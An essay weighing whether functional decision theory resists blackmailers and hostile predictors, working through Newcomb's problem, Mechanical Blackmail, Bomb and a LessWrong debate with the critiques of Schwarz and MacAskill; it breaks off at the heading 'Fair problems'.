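# Is Functional Decision Theory Secure Against Hostile Adversaries, or Only a Useful Heuristic?

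## Functional decision theory and the charge that it can be exploited

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of her decision procedure that would give the best result, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure. The theory has two older rivals. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best causal effects, and under evidential decision theory (EDT), the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The three theories agree on most everyday choices. They give different answers when somebody predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, as blackmailers often do because they prefer victims who will pay. Defenders of FDT therefore present it as, among other things, a protection against extortion. Critics answer that a sufficiently spiteful or stubborn opponent can still hurt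 an FDT agent, and that the theory is at best a good rule for ordinary cases.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought it to the *Journal of Philosophy*. The theory has gained little support among academic decision theorists. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that he refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions, and that the editors rejected it.

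Schwarz also puts his finger on what drives the paper: its authors measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good that pattern is for the agent. This makes security a more awkward matter for FDT than for its rivals. A causal decision theorist can shrug at losing money to a clever predictor, on the ground that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Someone who recommends a theory because its followers do well cannot so easily shrug at an opponent against whom they do badly. (There is an escape clause. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, those whose outcome depends only on what the agent does in them and not on which theory she follows.)

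### Newcomb's problem under the three theories

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if he expected the agent to leave box A behind, and he has since left. The agent may now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

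| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under all three theories, the agent maximises expected utility, with dollars here standing in for utility. For each act *a*, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome *o* by the probability that *o* would come about if she did *a*, then adds up the results. The theories differ only on how she should construct the hypothetical situation in which she does *a*.

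A CDT agent evaluates each act by imagining that she performs it, changing only what the act would cause and holding everything else fixed. Nothing she does now can cause box B to fill or empty, so her probability that it is full, *p*, is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she will usually find box B empty.

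An EDT agent conditions on the act, as if she had just learned that she performed it. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the one-boxing payoff, which must be a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same sum a few pages later.)

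The FDT agent also one-boxes, and her sums are these:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent following functional decision theory imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer, rather than just her body moving differently or her evidence changing. Since the predictor made his forecast by working out what that procedure would answer, she supposes that the forecast would differ too. The predictor need not be close to perfect for this argument to work. If he is right with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005.

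FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, and the traditional case for separating them is the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion in the arteries makes people enjoy smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them lung cancer. An EDT agent abstains because finding herself smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The FDT agent does so because the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on her decision procedure, so her chance of cancer is the same whatever that procedure recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example a poor one because it requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires, and they advise philosophers to drop it. But they use it to draw the distinction at the centre of the theory, between correlations that run through a model of the agent and correlations that merely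 happen to hold.

### Subjunctive dependence

They explain the distinction with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them. Yet anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly confident that the other does too, because both are computing the same function. Their behaviour is subjunctively dependent because it depends on that shared function. Now suppose both calculators are also pink. If the owner of the first had bought a green one, the second would still be pink, so there is no subjunctive dependence between the colours. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else had the display been different.

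On this picture, a predictor who forecasts an agent's choice by modelling her reasoning is a second calculator. His model may be crude, and calculators sometimes make errors, for example when a cosmic ray strikes the circuit. Such errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it, which is why the FDT calculations above use 0.99 instead of 1.

The calculator analogy doesn't explain how to reason about outputs a procedure can't produce. A fixed procedure given a fixed input has only one possible output. If the agent's procedure in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. A claim about what would be true on such a supposition is a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to evaluate these. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing which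 things in the world depend on the output of her procedure. She then intervenes on the node for that output, much as a CDT agent intervenes on the node for her physical act, and follows the arrows outward. They say that working out how she could derive the graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. If the graph lacked the arrow from her procedure to the predictor's forecast, her calculation in Newcomb's problem would be the CDT calculation, which favours taking both boxes by $1,000.

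### Acts and policies

So far the agent has been choosing an act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which she chooses a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what she does in each situation she might observe. They present this formulation only in two footnotes.

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor, still 99% accurate, fills box B if and only if he expects that the agent would take only box B if she saw both boxes full. She might see box B full or empty, and in either case she can take only box B or both boxes, so there are four possible policies.

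| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent who has looked and found box B full should take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and nothing is left uncertain. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 because she keeps to the policy that looked best before she saw anything, the one at the top of the table. Decision theorists call such an agent "updateless".

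Many people find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the case has the same structure as Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, where intuition tends to go the other way. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, she gains nothing by paying, but travellers who reason like that rarely reach the city. The reply has some force, though it leaves open whether the hitchhiker should pay because it is rational or because she owes the driver her life. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that moral feeling influences the intuition.

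In the transparent problem, it makes no difference whether the agent selects a whole policy or only her response to what she has seen, holding her other responses fixed. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference matters, so far as they can tell, only where there are several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one raises her left hand and the other her right. A copy who considers only what to do in her own room must already know what her procedure selects for the other room. Choosing the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2" settles both choices at once. Since any conflict between a threatener and a victim involves at least two agents, the policy version is the relevant one for assessing security.

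Receiving a threat is an observation, like seeing that a box is full. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the threat arrived, so it may refuse a blackmailer whom CDT and EDT agents would pay.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A thread on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality and artificial intelligence, contains a very brief version of the suggestion that such an agent is still open to attack. The blogger omnizoid, who had recently published the opinion that FDT is crazy, started the thread, *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, to find an opponent. (In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn describes accepting the offer.) Most of those who replied favored the theory. An AI alignment researcher wrote that, from omnizoid's standpoint, their own position was roughly that FDT is entirely correct. Another commenter knew of no problem in which FDT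 leads to a wrong decision. A more guarded reply called FDT a major advance but said it was broken in particular ways, the first being its assumption that there is a unique way to say which function a given physical system is computing.

One commenter was willing to debate, but not about FDT, because FDT is "indeed, exploitable". When asked to explain, the commenter said that FDT is a reasonable heuristic but "not secure against pathological hostile action", and described two attacks. In the first, the adversary exploits the fact that an FDT agent has in effect committed herself to FDT rather than to the goals it is supposed to serve, and creates a situation in which following FDT doesn't serve those goals. In the second, the adversary changes his own values so that he wants to make functional decision theorists look stupid for its own sake, and then blackmails them.

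An objector answered that altering one's values in this way is a threat by proxy, and that because FDT agents ignore such threats, there is no incentive to do it. The commenter replied, "Not if you do it anyway." The objector pointed out that announcing such an intention in the hope that an FDT agent will yield is very different from carrying it out. The commenter agreed and claimed, with an emoji, to have carried it out in the last negotiation with a self-described FDT agent. Neither side moved much over several more rounds. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because the participants used "exploitable" to mean different things.

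### Four meanings of "exploitable"

Calling an agent exploitable sometimes means only that an adversary can harm her, leaving her worse off than she would be if he did not exist. This is a very weak accusation. A vandal who breaks every window in the street harms all the residents, whatever decision theory they follow. Another example is the story of Death in Damascus, from which Levinstein and Soares take their title. Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. The FDT agent stays in Damascus, saves the $1,000 and dies. She is worse off because Death exists, but it would be odd to blame her decision theory for that.

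Calling an agent "exploitable" usually implies that an adversary can profit by targeting it. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this when they call EDT agents "systematically exploitable", and they support the claim with a case known as XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying proves that there are no termites. But the probability of termites, *t*, is the same whether or not she is the sort of person who pays, and being that sort costs her an additional (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average. The sender receives that money, so he has a reason to seek out EDT agents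 rather than CDT or FDT agents, who both refuse to pay.

Someone who calls FDT exploitable might also mean that it is the wrong theory to have, because a follower of another theory would do better against the same adversary. This can be true even when the adversary neither harms the agent nor profits from her. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else. He does not make the FDT agent poorer and gains nothing by leaving her out, but she does worse than an EDT agent. One can construct such examples against any theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe when they deny that any decision theory could outperform all others in all settings. The comparison is more informative when the adversary has no interest in theories as such, as in the case of Death. Suppose the doomed agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict, so that letting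 it choose her city gives her an even chance of escape. The FDT agent buys it. A CDT agent, on the analysis in the same paper, refuses because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, and so already acts as though her chance of survival were at least one half.

In the strictest sense, which comes from the theory of betting, an agent is exploitable if there is a set of offers, each of which she judges acceptable, that together lose her money whatever happens. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that CDT's errors about predictors would allow someone to turn a CDT agent into a money pump, but they don't explain how. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a version of such a scheme. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 into each box that he predicted she would not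 buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. He can have predicted the purchase of at most one box, so at least one contains $3, and the buyer must therefore give at least one box a probability of one half or more of containing the money. A CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more, so she buys it. But the box she buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and she loses an average of 25 cents.

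The seller can turn this expected loss into a certain one by approaching her the day before and offering to call off the sale for 20 cents. His prediction does not depend on whether she accepts. She can foresee that tomorrow she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She has then lost that money no matter what is in the boxes, although she could have kept it all by declining both offers. An FDT agent who takes the seller's prediction to depend on her own decision procedure values whichever box she might buy at 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so she declines to buy and has no need to pay for a cancellation. This does not show that she is safe from every other set of bets a more ingenious seller might devise.

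In the LessWrong exchange, the commenter who accuses FDT of being exploitable is mostly talking about harm. The commenter's stated aim is for FDT agents to lose. It counts as a win if they give in, but the commenter is also quite content if they refuse, because then FDT looks stupid. The adversary does profit, but in a peculiar way, because he has changed his values so that he gains from every outcome.

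The reply that appeals to threats by proxy is about whether the adversary profits, judged by the values he had before he rewrote them. Someone who originally wanted only paperclips gets none by tormenting people who will not pay, so he has no reason to become a tormentor. This does not answer the charge of harm, because a person can do things he has no reason to do. The author also concedes that if the adversary had wanted to hurt FDT agents from the start, and the agent believed this, she would pay him. The author regards this as harmless trade between parties with different values, but someone who measures profit by the adversary's actual values would call it successful extortion.

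Elsewhere, *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* argues that one can construct a punisher for any decision theory. An FDT agent who meets a punisher of FDT agents does get punished, but "how is that exploitable?" The assumption is evidently that a theory is at fault only if another does better, and that every alternative has its own punisher. This seems right about how theories rank overall, but it does not show that FDT does as well as any alternative against this particular adversary. The defence in fact concedes that it does not, since it accepts that someone who expected to meet him and had yet to choose a decision theory should not choose FDT.

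The commenter speaks of putting FDT agents in a "lose-lose situation", but nobody in the thread alleges a certain loss in the betting sense, where the victim accepts a series of offers that each look good to her. The victim here does badly whether she pays or refuses because someone wishes her ill, which can happen to the follower of any theory. An objection to FDT in particular needs an adversary who has no special grudge against the theory but gains, by the goals he already had, from singling out its followers.

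## Refusing blackmail: why it deters, and what it costs when the threat comes anyway

FDT should do best against an ordinary blackmailer with no interest in decision theory. He wants money, so he looks for people who will pay and prefers to leave everyone else alone. The last dilemma Yudkowsky and Soares work through, Mechanical Blackmail, has this kind of adversary.

### Mechanical Blackmail

The blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it. The program also sends the victim a letter explaining the situation. The blackmailer perfectly predicts how she would respond to the letter, and because he does not want to ruin himself, he starts the program only if he predicts that she would pay.

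A blackmailer whose demand is refused usually gains nothing by carrying out his threat, especially if doing so would ruin him too, so his victim may doubt that he will. The program removes that doubt. By the time the victim reads the letter, she can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000.

CDT and EDT agents therefore pay. Paying causes the program to stop, and the news that one has paid is much better than the news that one has refused. The blackmailer can work this out as easily as anyone, so he sends them letters. Both agents would be better off as people who refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that either would pay in advance for a way to bind herself to refusing. (Against a perfect predictor, such a device is worth anything up to the $1,000 that it saves.)

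The FDT agent compares two possible outputs of her procedure for the case in which a letter arrives. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it, the letter comes and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he foresees that and never starts the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, just as she leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. She learns from the letter which of her responses is at issue, but she still counts the possibility that no letter ever came.

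In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that this is a peculiar way to assess an act. Refusing is supposed to be good because of situations where nobody blackmails the agent and she has nothing to refuse. Yet in plain English, if she were to refuse, someone would have to be blackmailing her. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to talk only about what would happen if FDT gave a certain output, not about what would happen if the agent performed the act. The peculiarity largely goes away if the agent is choosing a policy, because a policy of refusing can be worth having even if she never uses it.

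### When refusing is worth the risk

Real blackmailers make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse, and so blackmails her. Let *R* be the ransom and *D* the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a person who would pay always gets a letter, which gives these expected losses:

- Pay: *R*.
- Refuse: *e* × *D*.

Refusing is better whenever *e* is smaller than *R*/*D*, which is 0.1% for a ransom of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000. In their example the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and the FDT agent refuses. They add that she would pay if the error rate were "0.011%". This must be a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average. At 0.011% it would cost only $110, giving her even more reason to refuse.

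The threshold is far stricter than in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is better as soon as the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. A blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, the accuracy Yudkowsky and Soares give most of their other predictors, wrongly targets one refuser in a hundred. Refusing him therefore costs $10,000 on average and saves at most $1,000, so the FDT agent pays. FDT agents refuse only blackmailers who predict very well or who demand a large share of the damage they threaten, so it is misleading to say without qualification that they do not give in to blackmail. Someone with a known error rate of 1% can get nearly $10,000 out of an FDT agent by threatening her with a loss of $1,000,000. A CDT agent would do worse, handing over almost the whole million.

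Nor is the error rate all that matters. If the blackmailer overlooks some of the people who would pay, and targets a payer with probability *p*, then refusing is better when *e*/*p* is smaller than *R*/*D*. So the policy works to the extent that he targets refusers less often than payers. If he sends letters to everybody without troubling to predict anything, the two probabilities are equal, and an FDT agent pays any ransom smaller than the damage. (Adversaries who ignore incentives altogether raise further problems, which come later.)

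Refusal deters by the same arithmetic, because each mistake in Mechanical Blackmail also costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. Suppose he screens a large population with an error rate of 0.09%, and a fraction *r* would refuse. For each person he screens, he expects to collect (1 − *r*) × $1,000 from payers and lose *r* × $900 by mistakenly threatening refusers. He breaks even when *r* is about 53%. If more people than that would refuse, he is better off giving up blackmail, which also benefits the people who would have paid him. If he knows that a particular target follows FDT and will refuse at his error rate, he should expect to lose money by threatening her. Much of this deterrence comes from the damage to himself. A blackmailer who could publish the secret at no cost to himself would still gain nothing by threatening refusers, but he would lose nothing by it.

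### Holding the letter

At an error rate of 0.09%, about one refuser in 1,100 receives a letter anyway. She can infer that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her. Paying would still reduce her loss from $1,000,000 to $1,000, but under FDT she refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. The FDT agent refuses, they say, because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who makes such decisions. She would not even want to switch to CDT until the danger had passed, because she reckons that a procedure that switched when a letter arrived would attract more letters. They admit that these are "odd conclusions", and that someone might take enough oddness as evidence that FDT will do badly in some fair test nobody has thought of yet. Critics may say she is deluded about what she controls, but they answer that a CDT agent in a deterministic world is no better placed, since she too compares several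 acts when only one can happen. That seems a fair answer to the charge of delusion, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who just thinks that losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

Schwarz makes the same objection with a much smaller ransom. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a single $1 payment to a blackmailer would keep it secret. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a follower of FDT might find herself in this position. She is also certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal to future blackmailers. The FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz cannot see how that is relevant to someone who already faces the threat and cannot choose to avoid it.

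A commenter told Schwarz in 2022 that he had misapplied the theory, since an FDT agent facing a fallible blackmailer will pay if the demand is small enough, and one can calculate how small. Schwarz agreed that she might pay, depending on the error rate, but replied that some blackmailers would be reliable enough for her to refuse even $1. He is right, and that is all his example needs. But under the threshold rule, if ruin would cost her $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. A smaller ransom makes her refusal look sillier, but it also makes the situation proportionally rarer for people who refuse.

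Omnizoid gives an extreme case, which Heighn quotes in full. A blackmailer picks one victim a year and threatens to tell the world all her most embarrassing secrets unless she pays him $1. The chance that he picks someone who wouldn't give in is one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Omnizoid calls refusing "totally crazy". Heighn values the secrets at $1,000,000 and concludes that refusing is the better policy, because it carries a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000, while paying means losing $1 almost for certain.

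Heighn adds that the blackmailer might simply blackmail everyone, with only one person in a googol refusing, and that in this case an FDT agent pays. Omnizoid specifies how likely a victim is to be a refuser, but the threshold rule depends on how likely a refuser is to become a victim, which can be a very different number. If one person in a million refuses and the blackmailer picks his victims at random, only one victim in a million will be a refuser, but a refuser is as likely to be blackmailed as anyone else, so an FDT agent in that world should pay the dollar.

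Few people's intuitions about the case will depend on this distinction, and omnizoid's do not. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answers that nearly all of Heighn's replies make the same mistake. In omnizoid's view, FDT may be a fine account of what type of agent to be, but it is a terrible account of how to act wisely once in the situation. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, denies that these are separate questions.

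The two sides use different tests. In a 2019 reply to another commenter, Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He prefers to compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. In the blackmail problem, this means comparing only agents who have already received the threat, and those who pay do better. FDT's defenders also count the agents who were never threatened. Schwarz says he cannot prove that his test is the more adequate one, and FDT's defenders have no neutral proof for theirs either.

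### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to move beyond competing intuitions by stating a principle he thinks any decision theory must respect and describing a case in which FDT violates it.

In the case called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would choose. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right, and left it empty if he predicted Left. He errs once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

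MacAskill's argument can be set out in steps:

1. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act with the highest utility. (This is the principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.)
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that taking Left means burning to death and that taking Right means losing $100.
3. Burning to death is worse than losing $100.
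4. So she should take Right.
5. An agent who follows FDT takes Left.
6. So FDT is wrong.

He offers little support for step 1 beyond its plausibility. Expected utility theory is a method for coping with uncertainty, and he thinks that where there is none, one can just pick the better outcome. Some might object that a sensible person is never completely certain about the world. He replies that she is certain of anything that is part of her evidence, and that one could also write a similar principle for near-certainty.

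Step 5 follows from the threshold rule that the FDT agent applies to blackmail, with $100 as the ransom and death as the damage. If her policy is to take Right, she almost always finds a bomb in Left and loses $100. With a policy of taking Left, she almost always finds Left empty and loses nothing, but she dies once in a trillion trillion times. Heighn concludes that Left is correct for anyone who values her life at less than $100 trillion trillion.

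MacAskill's description does not say what the simulated agent sees, as a commenter on his essay noticed. Suppose she sees an empty Left box. She will take it, and the predictor will leave the real box empty unless he makes a mistake. If the real agent then sees a bomb, she knows that the predictor has erred, and she can take Right without changing the response he simulated. An updateless agent does take Right here, so there is no dispute. MacAskill's result requires the simulated agent to see a bomb as well.

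But if the predictor does simulate the agent, an agent who sees a bomb may wonder whether she is the simulation. Some defenders of FDT welcome this, because a simulated agent who takes Left comes to no harm and saves her real counterpart $100. The commenter, however, concludes that someone who cares only about herself should take Right, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and Left will kill her if she is real. The updateless theories cannot accommodate this selfishness, which human beings plausibly have. Critics can also stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so that any agent who wonders whether she is the simulation already knows she is real. The appeal to simulation therefore supports FDT only for agents who care about their copies as much as they care about themselves.

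Other commenters dispute step 2. They argue that if the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, almost any other explanation of the note is more likely than an error, including that the predictor lied. This would be good advice for someone who found such a note in real life, but it is a weak objection here because in MacAskill's version the boxes are open and the agent can see the bomb.

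A more useful complaint concerns the stakes. One commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death whoever presses it. The commenter thinks most people would refuse to press it, for reasons that have nothing to do with FDT, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $99. An FDT agent who sees that the fine is in Left still takes Left and loses $1,000, when she could have lost $100. Her choice looks stubborn rather than insane, so the original example is horrifying partly because of the fire. But the choice still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, and anyone who found that principle convincing before should find it convincing here.

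### Replies to the principle

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories of this family, replied beneath the essay that Guaranteed Payoffs is the wrong standard. He judges a policy by its expected value before the observation, using the probabilities stated in the problem. By that standard, an agent who takes Left does far better, because the odds are a trillion trillion to one that she will save $100 and never see a bomb. Demski compares an agent who does see one and complains to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls it foolish. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents predictably end up in it, and should score them on the whole process.

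MacAskill objects to this standard. Suppose I used to believe that I prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both I prefer hummus. Choosing by my earlier beliefs would seem to make me order avocado. Demski answers that it wouldn't, because a policy can depend on what I learn. Even by my earlier beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado regardless". I think this is right, and it corrects the common misunderstanding that updateless agents don't respond to evidence. In most situations their policy matches what they would do by updating in the usual way. It differs in cases like Bomb because there someone has acted on a prediction of how they would respond.

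The comparison with the gambler works less well because he has already lost his money and can do nothing about it, while the agent in Bomb has not yet lost anything and can walk away for $100. A commenter who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compared judging her by this one outcome to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed. That comparison has the same flaw, since the passengers have no second decision to make.

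The same commenter offers a better example, in which the loser can still back out. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against your $1. If you win, you may demand the $2, but he will pay only if he predicts that you would have paid him had you lost. If you lose, you may pay the dollar or back out, and nothing else in your life depends on which you do. You call heads and the coin comes up tails. Guaranteed Payoffs tells you to back out, since paying is certain to cost you a dollar and gain you nothing. But people who would back out never collect when they win, so the bet is worth nothing to them, while it is worth 50 cents (half of $2 minus half of $1) to people who would pay. Getting the winnings therefore requires being ready to pay after a loss, even though that loss is then as certain as the one in the bomb case.

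Several other commenters make the same point with Parfit's hitchhiker, who by Guaranteed Payoffs should keep her $1,000 once she has reached the city.

These examples show that people who obey Guaranteed Payoffs end up worse off, but MacAskill can accept this and still defend the principle. In his view, one can have good reason to become someone who keeps such bargains, and keeping them can still be irrational when the time comes. The examples refute him only if a policy's success determines whether each act under it is rational, which is the point in dispute. The commenter with the coin concedes that moving from considering the effects of one's act to considering everything that depends on one's decision needs a justification, and finds the existing case less compelling than it should be.

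### Bomb as ransomware

A 2026 defence of FDT, which also proposes a more pragmatic version of the theory, recasts the predictor in Bomb as an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data. Taking Right means paying him $100 to get the data back, and taking Left means refusing and bearing a large loss. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted his effort and may have the police after him, so he attacks only if he predicts that the company will pay. He therefore almost never attacks a company whose policy is to refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times he predicts wrongly, and the company loses its data because it will not pay $100. On this reading, the company has a good policy despite that loss, just as players in game theory often accept a bad result in one situation to get better results in others.

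As its author says openly, the translation adds a loss for the extortionist if the company refuses. The predictor in Bomb loses nothing and has no motive. MacAskill's description doesn't suggest that the predictor receives the $100.

In the FDT calculation, the agent's expected losses are the same whether the predictor acts out of greed, as an experiment or because he is mad. She needs to know only that he places the bomb if he expects her to take Right. So the ransomware story correctly explains why an FDT agent takes Left and why that policy usually saves her money.

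Most of us can see why a company would refuse to pay a ransom, because refusing hurts the criminal and discourages him and others from trying again. MacAskill deliberately excluded such effects from Bomb. His predictor is long dead, there is nobody else in the universe, and no one will ever predict the agent again. So if refusing the ransom seems reasonable because of its later effects, that isn't evidence about Bomb. For a fair comparison, the company would have to be certain that its refusal will stay secret, that the extortionist will not suffer by it, and that no one will ever attack it again. I suspect that most people would then tell it to pay the $100. Translating Bomb into a ransomware case helps explain the policy, but it gives no independent reason to think that burning to death is rational.

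Bomb has little to do with security. Nobody in the original case makes a demand or profits from the agent's choice, and the predictor shows no sign of wanting to harm her. An adversary could not use it to exploit FDT agents, since they nearly always keep their $100 and he could expect to kill one only after a trillion trillion attempts. If Bomb is a good objection, it counts against FDT as an account of rational action.

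Another article from 2026, this one against FDT, repeats the argument from Bomb and adds a case in which the loss is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only those he predicts would do it. Waking up is very good for the sleeper. An agent who follows FDT should therefore cut off her leg when the time comes, although she has been awake for thirty years and nothing she does now could send her back to sleep.

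Every FDT agent who wakes up in this case loses a leg, so a defender cannot reply that the critic has picked out one unlucky outcome in a trillion trillion. But the agent also benefits, because people who would cut off the leg wake 99.9% of the time, while those who would refuse wake 0.1% of the time. Heighn, replying to an earlier case in which a predictor creates only people who will cut off their legs, says that the agent makes her decision twice, once in her own head and once in the predictor's. It is better to exist without legs than not to exist at all, even though having legs is better than not having them.

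The sleeper is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that she stands to lose a leg instead of $1,000. People who think the hitchhiker should pay and the sleeper should keep her leg need to find a difference between the two cases. One difference may be that the driver did the hitchhiker a service and would lose money if she cheated him, while the predictor gains nothing from the amputation. If that difference explains their judgments, the sleeper's case supports the suspicion that moral feeling influences intuitions about the hitchhiker.

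### What the critics concede

Even FDT's critics seem to accept that a policy of refusing to pay deters a blackmailer who predicts well and wants to be paid. Schwarz agrees that people known to follow FDT are less likely to face blackmail. MacAskill counts blackmail among the cases where the right sort of person to be can differ from the right act to perform. According to the 2026 paper attacking FDT, it is better to be someone who would not pay if a highly reliable predictor blackmails only those who would.

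FDT's defenders and critics disagree about someone who adopts a policy of refusing blackmail and is blackmailed anyway. Defenders consider her refusal rational because it belongs to the best policy. Critics consider the act irrational, though it may come from a disposition she was wise to acquire.

This disagreement has some bearing on security, because the policy deters only if the agent will carry it out. A CDT agent may think that a reputation for refusing would be useful but that paying is the rational response to an actual letter. When the letter comes she pays, and a good predictor knows that she will. To make her refuse, Schwarz suggests giving her different values. A victim with enough pride would rather see herself and the blackmailer both ruined than submit, so refusing becomes the best act even by CDT's standard, and she is as poor a target as a follower of FDT. A binding contract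 made in advance would serve the same purpose. The FDT agent needs neither pride nor a contract, because she already believes that refusing is correct. Each of these protects the victim only from a blackmailer who would leave her alone if he expected her to refuse.

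## Adversaries who punish an agent for the theory it follows

Some adversaries will threaten an agent regardless of how it would respond. In the LessWrong thread *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, the commenter who calls FDT insecure claims to blackmail people because they use FDT. Being disposed to refuse blackmail would not protect these people from the threat.

According to the commenter, FDT conflates the decision to use FDT with the decision to follow the strategy it recommends. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, who reacts to the strategy, this one reacts only to the agent's adoption of FDT.

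In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares treat an FDT agent as certain that she follows FDT, and that she holds this fixed whichever output she supposes. So when she decides what to do about a letter, she never considers having had a different theory. But adopting a theory can itself be an act. If she can rewrite her decision procedure before the adversary looks at it, she can evaluate the rewrite like any other act. The problem is mostly timing, because once the adversary has found out which theory she follows, nothing she can still decide will placate him.

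### Fair problems

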